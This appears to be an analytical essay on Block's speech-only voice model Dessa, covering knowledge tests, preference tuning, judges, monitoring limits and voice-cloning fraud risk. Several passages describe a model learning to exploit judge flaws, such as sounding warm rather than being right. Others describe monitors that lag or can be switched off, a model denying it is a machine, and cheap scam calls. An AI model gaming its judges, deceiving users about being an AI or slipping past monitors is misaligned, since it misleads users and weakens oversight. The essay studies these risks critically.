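The student was tested on Known-1000, a collection of facts with the last word or words missing. A synthetic voice read out the beginnings of the sentences, and the student continued each one five times. A speech recogniser transcribed the continuations, and an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the transcript.

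| Model | Text used while learning speech | Hours of speech | Right on the first try | Right within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, with written prompts | Text model | None | 46.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with written prompts | Text model | None | 60.8% | 86.6% |
| Student of Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 45,000 | 9.1% | 22.4% |
| Student of Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 135,000 | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio-7B | Yes | Over 100 million | 26.0% | 49.5% |
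| SLAM-Large | No | 81,000 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Smaller Llama-Mimi | No | 240,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Larger Llama-Mimi | No | 240,000 | 0.9% | 2.9% |

Comparing the last two columns helps to distinguish learned facts from lucky guesses. If the smaller student had a 9.1% chance on every try at every question, it would answer 38% of the questions correctly at least once in five tries (1 − 0.909⁵). It got only 22.4%, so its successes must be concentrated on facts it has learned fairly well. For SLAM-Large, the same calculation gives 5.9%, close to the actual 5.5%, which is roughly what occasional lucky guesses would produce.

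The larger Llama-Mimi's continuations had roughly matched a small speech-text model's in perplexity, but here it gave almost no correct facts. A listener who judged it by how sensibly it talked would badly overestimate its factual knowledge.

The table doesn't test whether models can learn facts from speech. Llama-Mimi started as Meta's Llama, which would very probably complete most of these sentences in writing. Its training on speech either erased that knowledge or left the model unable to express it in sound. The students likewise inherited their facts from Qwen3, so distillation helped them keep knowledge rather than learn new facts through speech, and they still lost more than half of what they had inherited.

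The choice of facts also favours text. The collection includes only facts that GPT-2, an older text model, could already complete, and such facts are common in encyclopaedias. A fair test for Dessa would include more of what people chat about, such as films, football, food and supermarket prices.

MiMo-Audio is a useful upper reference point for Block's model. It learned from over 100 million hours of speech, as well as text, and still gave fewer correct answers than the smallest Qwen3. Although most of its answers would still be wrong, Block's model would be a remarkable research result if it got even 10% right on the first try without any text.

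### The forgotten film title

The best evidence that Dessa knows any facts is the clip in which a person can't think of a film's title and Dessa supplies it. Block writes under the clip that Dessa "knows a surprising amount, considering every fact it has come from raw sound".

One correct title can't establish a success rate, just as six good clips can't. Even a model that gets only one title in twenty right has a 92% chance of getting at least one right in 50 tries (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92).

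The conversation may also have supplied much of the information needed to name a film. Picking one film out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. If the person's description leaves only four candidates, it has supplied 8 of those bits and the model has to supply the other 2. When a speaker gets as far as "*The Silence of the*", the model can finish the title just because its words usually occur together, without having learned anything else about the film.

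The clip is still some evidence of knowledge, because Dessa had to connect a title with something the person said. Given the earlier count, we would expect a speech-only model to know a popular film, and it would be much more surprising if it knew the treaty's date.

Block could settle whether Dessa can identify films from speech by testing it on 300 spoken descriptions, chosen in advance and containing no words from the films' titles. Publishing all 300 answers would give a success rate with a margin of error of at most 6 percentage points. The list should include obscure films and a few descriptions that fit no film, to show how often Dessa just names a famous one.

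### What people say but rarely write

Speech also contains information that text models lack. *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (2026) reports how text models did on a written test about sound. Every model family scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on phonetics than on all other subjects. The models did especially poorly on questions about how spoken words and sentences sound, presumably because they were trained without audio.

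A model trained only on speech can learn which words rhyme in Glasgow but not in Texas, how people say a name they are unsure of, and how "fine" sounds when something is wrong. But this may not help it answer questions. Dessa could follow a pattern in its own speech without being able to describe it, just as a child can make rhymes years before she can explain what a rhyme is. A test should therefore have the model complete a rhyme as well as say whether two words rhyme.

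Some knowledge is hardly ever written down, such as family stories, how to get an old machine to start, or what the neighbours really thought of the mayor. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, estimates that roughly 3,000 of about 7,000 living languages are probably unwritten. A text model has nothing to learn from in those languages, which is the strongest argument for Block's approach. Somebody would still have to record them, though, and Dessa probably needed over a million hours of speech, when even a few hundred hours is a lot for a small language.

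The 10 to 15 points also suggest that text models learn some of this. They answer many of the phonetic questions correctly because people also write about pronunciation. Writing contains most of the facts found in speech that can be stated in a sentence, and many more.

### Block's three open questions

Block lists three questions for researchers: how efficiently models trained only on speech learn language and facts compared with models trained on text, how efficiently they can learn new languages, and what kinds of in-context learning they can perform. Fairly simple experiments could address each question, though some would be expensive.

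A speech model might know less than an ordinary text model because sound is harder to learn from or because conversation contains fewer facts. Comparing the two models would not separate these causes, but training three models of the same size from random weights could. One would learn from recordings, another from transcripts of those recordings, and the third from the same number of words of web text. If the transcript model knew more than the speech model, the cause would be the difficulty of learning from sound. Any advantage of the web model over the transcript model would come from what people talk about in conversation.

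Chou and colleagues have already compared speech and transcripts in this way, but they started all their models from a text model, which would spoil a test of facts. The transcripts would also let researchers count how often each fact comes up. If the transcript model answered half of the questions about facts mentioned 100 times in its training data, and the speech model needed 400 mentions to do as well, learning from speech would be a quarter as efficient.

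The questions could come from SpeechMMLU, which the developers of MiMo-Audio made by having a synthesiser read out a well-known set of exam questions. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) explains that each question exists in four versions, with speech or text for the question and speech or text for the answer. A developer can therefore measure how much worse a model does when the same question is spoken rather than written. Only the version with a spoken question and a spoken answer would work for Dessa, and exam questions would probably be too hard for it.

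To test whether knowing English helps Dessa learn Hindi, a researcher could train it further on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours of Hindi, and train a new model of the same design from random weights on the same recordings. If Dessa did as well after 1,000 hours as the new model did after 10,000, its English training would have reduced the Hindi it needed by 90%. The researcher should also retest Dessa's English, since models often forget an old language while learning a new one.

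The nearest existing example is *Human-1*, a full-duplex Hindi model that the Indian company Josh Talks built from Moshi. It learned from 26,000 hours of spontaneous conversation by 14,695 speakers. Human-1 shows that a voice model can learn a new language from far less speech than Moshi's original 7 million hours, but it also has a vocabulary of 32,000 written Hindi pieces, which Dessa would lack. A further test would be to ask Dessa in Hindi about a fact that appeared only in its English recordings. A correct answer would mean that the model stores at least some facts in a form that doesn't depend on the sounds of one language.

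In-context learning means using something from earlier in the same conversation, with no change to the model's weights. A text model can often work out a task from a few examples in its prompt. To test Dessa for this ability, someone could say "hot, cold; up, down; big" and see whether it answers "small", then try pairs that follow an invented rule, which can't have been in its training data.

A tester could use invented facts to test Dessa's memory. She could mention that her sister Maren keeps bees in Lund, talk about other things for one, five or twenty minutes, and then ask where the honey comes from. Other conversations would leave out the sister, to show how often Dessa says Lund by chance. Dessa reportedly mixes up names in Block's own clips, so it might do badly even after a minute. In a version of the test that only makes sense for speech, the tester would pronounce an invented name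 unusually and check whether Dessa copies her pronunciation when it uses the name ten minutes later.

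## Instructing and checking a model that has no text

Many of the tests suggested so far assume that Dessa will answer questions, but a model trained only to continue conversations may do something else. The developer of a text assistant can write "You work on a bank's helpline" at the top of a conversation, and post-training has taught the model to follow such instructions, but Dessa can't read them. Block writes, "Nobody steers it", and adds that Dessa picks its own words, voice and personality.

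A model that learned by prediction picks a personality by sampling from its probabilities. The recordings contain many speakers, and the model continues as one of them might. This would explain the clip in which Dessa talked about a newborn son and a tiring job picking produce, since people in recorded conversations have jobs and children.

The training data also creates a problem with honesty. If Block's account is right, every speaker in it was human, so Dessa's most likely answer to "Are you a robot?" is a laugh or a "no". Unless Block corrected this after pretraining, which it doesn't mention doing, Dessa will probably deny being a machine.

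### Recordings, examples and selected dialogues

A developer can start by choosing the training recordings. Leaving out shouting matches should produce a calmer model, but one trained on few examples of someone calming an angry person down. The choice affects every conversation equally, so it can't make the model act as a helpline in one conversation and a language tutor in another.

Example speech is more flexible. Before the user joins, the developer plays the model a minute of conversation in which the model's own track has the desired voice and manner. People seldom change their voice or character halfway through a recording, so the model tends to continue in the same way. This works well for voices. Google's AudioLM could continue in a stranger's voice after hearing three seconds of it.

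Teaching a task by example is harder. In *Exploring In-Context Learning of Textless Speech Language Model for Speech Classification Tasks*, Hsu, Chang and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's GSLM four short recordings, each followed by a label, and then a fifth for it to label. The labels were arbitrary speech units, so the model had to work out from the examples what each one stood for. On spoken Arabic commands, it was right 3.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for picking one of the four labels at random. GSLM usually failed to give any of the labels.

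The researchers then added five trainable vectors to the model's input and trained only these, using similar exercises on other recordings. GSLM now gave one of the labels over 90% of the time and got 40.9% of the Arabic commands right, though it had not been trained on them. Its lead over random picks was smaller for recognising emotion, at 47.7% against 41.0%. GSLM is tiny by today's standards, but Hsu and colleagues saw no sign that the larger TWIST could learn from examples either.

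Further training on selected dialogues could bring Dessa closer to following instructions. Actors could record conversations that open with a spoken brief, such as "you're on the bank's helpline tonight, and you're an AI", and follow it throughout. A model trained on enough of these might learn to follow new briefs. At the wages assumed earlier, $20 an hour for each of two speakers, 1,000 hours of conversation would cost $40,000.

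### How Align-SLM tunes a model on preferences

Selected dialogues give a model good examples to imitate but don't identify the faults in its own replies. Preference tuning addresses those faults by having the model produce several replies and training it towards the better ones. *Align-SLM*, by researchers at Amazon and National Taiwan University, describes how they used this method on TWIST.

The researchers gave the model about three seconds of an audiobook, cut at a word boundary, and sampled several continuations. A synthesiser turned each continuation into sound, and Whisper transcribed it. Mistral 7B, a text model, scored the transcript from 1 to 5 for how likely and meaningful it was after the prompt. A continuation needed at least 3 points to count as good, and it counted as bad if it scored 1 or kept repeating itself.

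The training method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each pair of a good and a bad continuation, the penalty is:

penalty = −log₂ σ(β × [ln(p(good) ÷ p₀(good)) − ln(p(bad) ÷ p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to a continuation, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before tuning. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is 0, σ gives one half, and the penalty is 1 bit. If training doubles the probability of the good continuation and halves that of the bad one, then with β = 1, σ gives 0.8 and the penalty falls to 0.32 bits.

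After one round, the researchers sampled new continuations from the tuned model and raised the bar, so that a good one needed 4 points and one with 2 now counted as bad. These are the results for the version with 7 billion parameters, trained on the larger of two sets of audiobooks. The last column shows a cascade of Whisper and Meta's Llama 2:

| Measure | Before tuning | After two rounds | Cascade |
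|---|---|---|---|
| Word test | 73.5% | 77.9% | 79.2% |
| Grammar test | 58.8% | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| Story ending | 55.1% | 61.1% | 75.7% |
| Story topic | 75.4% | 86.8% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4o's rating of continuations, out of 5 | 2.70 | 3.50 | Not tested |

The model improved most at staying on topic and least at grammar. The gains came from training on choices between continuations rather than from additional training alone. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter version further on the same data raised its GPT-4o rating from 1.82 to 1.83, while one round of preference tuning raised it to 2.06.

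The choice of judge made a large difference. In another experiment with the smaller version, the researchers rewarded low perplexity instead of a high score from Mistral. Perplexity fell from 115 to 52, but GPT-4o's rating hardly changed and the score on story topics got worse. So the perplexity test proposed earlier for Dessa would mean little if Block had tuned the model for low perplexity.

*Align-SLM* is weak evidence about a model like Dessa, because TWIST started from a text model. Tuning may have brought out knowledge of language that TWIST already had from text. So the result doesn't settle whether post-training can give a model basic coherence it lacks, which Ramapuram and colleagues doubted.

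One reason for that doubt is that preference tuning can only favour something the model already produces occasionally. Ten tries will include a sensible continuation 65% of the time if one in ten makes sense, but only 1% of the time if one in 1,000 does. From the same audiobooks, the larger TWIST produced 63,000 usable pairs and the smaller one 39,000. Under the stricter standard of the second round, the larger model's total rose to 71,000 while the smaller one's fell to 20,000.

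The problem is even worse in long conversations. A model that goes wrong in one sentence out of ten gets through 50 sentences without a mistake about once in 200 tries, so the judge would have almost nothing good to choose. If Dessa can stay coherent for several minutes, it probably learned most of that ability in pretraining.

### Judges that listen

Mistral read transcripts, so it could not reward a kind tone or a well-timed pause, and *Align-SLM* leaves prosody to later work. For unwritten languages, the paper suggests translating the speech into a written language and judging the translation.

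Reading may be a poor substitute for listening even when only the words matter. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, used 100 prompts, each with two answers from text models. One group read the answers, and another heard a synthesiser speak them in a neutral voice. With about nine ratings per answer in each group, readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 prompts. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear winner, so part of the mismatch came from near-ties. The answers had also been written to be read, which may have put listeners off.

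A lab could pay people to listen instead. Broukhim and colleagues found that one listener's ratings are unreliable and that a dependable average takes about nine listeners. Their listeners earned $12 an hour and spent 136 seconds on each pair. At those rates, nine listeners for each of 50,000 pairs would cost about $204,000, which Block could easily afford.

The lab could then train a model to predict the listeners' choices. The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a judge for a text-to-speech system. The company's previous system used a speech recogniser to check the speech against the script, but laughs and long pauses altered the recogniser's output. The new judge is a small speech model that works directly on audio tokens and gives each performance a single score, though it still receives the written script. For Dessa, Block could leave out the script and train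 a copy of Dessa as the judge, which would keep the process free of text.

Other recent work on preferences depends more heavily on text. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) tunes how a model sounds separately from what it says. It does this by comparing recordings in which the model's written reply is identical, but a speech-only model has no written reply to hold constant.

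A model can learn to exploit the flaws of any judge. The *Align-SLM* researchers worried that their model might learn to make noises that Whisper and Mistral mistook for good sentences, so they checked the predicted sound quality and found that it had not dropped. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), a review of the field, finds that researchers rarely mention the problem. If the judges are human listeners, a model might learn that sounding warm wins more votes than being right.

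### Monitoring without a written plan

Moshi's inner monologue gives a monitoring program the exact words the model is about to say, but only a word or so ahead, so it is hardly a plan. A text model that reasons in writing before it answers provides much more to inspect. Dessa has no inner monologue or written reasoning, and any preparation it makes before speaking takes place in numbers that nobody can read directly.

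A monitor can still transcribe what Dessa says, but it will always lag behind the speech. If transcribing takes a second and judging the transcript takes another half, the user will have heard four or five more words by then. Holding the audio back for 1.5 seconds would let the monitor stop a sentence in time, but Dessa would lose the quick timing it was built for. On a laptop, the speech recogniser would also compete with Dessa for memory bandwidth, and the owner could switch the recogniser off.

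Even when the recogniser gets every word right, its transcript doesn't show whether "You'll be sorry" was said in sympathy or as a threat. Detecting the threat requires a second monitor that analyses the audio, and someone has to check that monitor too.

Researchers with access to Dessa's weights could also train a small classifier to recognise, say, talk of money from the model's internal numbers, using transcribed conversations as examples. Block doesn't say whether its early-access researchers will get the weights. The method that Sternberg and colleagues used to find hidden words in speech-text models won't work on Dessa, which has no written vocabulary.

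Testing before release also takes more work, because testers need to repeat each test in many voices. A spoken question varies with accent, mood and background noise, and a model that behaves well with a calm tester may not with a drunk or tearful one.

### Would a model that hears pain be safer?

Block gives safety as one of its three reasons for building Dessa, alongside curiosity and better understanding between people and AI. It argues that AI systems are becoming more powerful and independent while still barely able to detect emotion, so they may keep doing something that is hurting the person they are talking to, whereas a model that could hear the person's pain could stop.

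This is a good argument for giving AI systems audio, but not for leaving out text. If a caller says "no, go on" through gritted teeth, a cascade would continue because its language model receives only the words. A speech-text model can also hear a voice crack, and its developer can give it written instructions for responding. For now, the systems with the power and independence that worry Block are also built on text, so Dessa would have to pass what it detects to one of them. A much smaller emotion detector might be able to do the same.

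A model that can hear emotion is also useful to anyone who wants to exploit emotion. When it detects hesitation, it can offer to slow down, or it can press harder. Its response depends on post-training, the stage at which a model without text is hardest to control.

Croucher grants that lifelike voices could make health hotlines easier for elderly callers, comfort lonely people and cut the cost of creative work. But the same warmth that reassures an elderly caller would also make her more likely to trust a swindler who used the voice. He draws on a 2012 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, who asked why email fraudsters tell such absurd stories about Nigerian princes. Herley answered that handling replies takes the fraudster time, and an absurd story screens out everyone but the most gullible.

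A scam gang that can make calls cheaply doesn't need to pick out likely victims first. Suppose one call in 1,000 brings in $1,000 (an invented rate), so the average call earns $1. A gang that pays a person $5 a call loses money unless it screens its targets. If a laptop makes each call for a few cents of electricity, the gang can profitably call everyone.

As Block describes it, Dessa would be poorly suited to fraud. A fraudster needs a caller who sticks to a story, remembers the victim's name and gets the card number, but Dessa is hard to direct and reportedly mixes up names. Being hard to instruct gives it some protection against misuse. That protection would weaken if the weights got out, because anyone with recordings of successful scam calls could train the model further on them.

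### The Joe Rogan voice

Block's team has faced this problem before. In May 2019, Axios reported that the Toronto startup Dessa had made a copy of Joe Rogan's voice that sounded "nearly true to life". Vice's *This AI-Generated Joe Rogan Voice Sounds So Real It's Scary* names the engineers as Hashiam Kadhim, Joe Palermo and Rayhane Mama. Block now lists Kadhim and Mama as Dessa researchers. Vice's reporter took the startup's quiz and told the real Rogan from the fake in seven of eight cases.

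The system, called RealTalk, relied on text, unlike today's Dessa. It spoke whatever somebody typed, and it learned from eight hours of Rogan's speech with transcripts, split into about 4,000 one-sentence clips. The startup wrote in *We Just Created The Deepest Deepfake Yet. Here's Why* (Wevolver, 2019) that it aimed to alert the public to how realistic such fakes were becoming.

Dessa kept the model, code and data to itself. It argued that people could use them without much difficulty to swindle individuals or disrupt democracy. According to Futurism's *Faux Rogan*, Dessa's list of dangers included someone posing as an official to get into a high-security building. Dessa did publish a technical outline, and later released free tools for building fake-audio detectors. Square, as Block was then called, later bought Dessa.

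Withholding RealTalk may have delayed the misuse of voice imitation, but not by much. Croucher recalls that two days before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, voters got calls from an imitation of Joe Biden, which a consultant said had cost him $150 to make. The startup had predicted that others working on the same technology would make it faster and easier to use.

This time the team is asking for help before any general release. On Block's page, Thurairatnam calls a model that learned to talk from sound alone "new territory" and asks for "outside eyes on it". The page includes neither a list of questions for the early-access researchers nor a detection tool like those from 2019.

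Voice copying would be a sensible place for those researchers to start, and the test would take an afternoon. RealTalk needed eight hours of Rogan's speech, but AudioLM needed only three seconds of a stranger's. If Dessa continues recordings as AudioLM does, a few seconds of somebody's voice on its own track might be enough to make Dessa talk in that person's voice, live and on a laptop.
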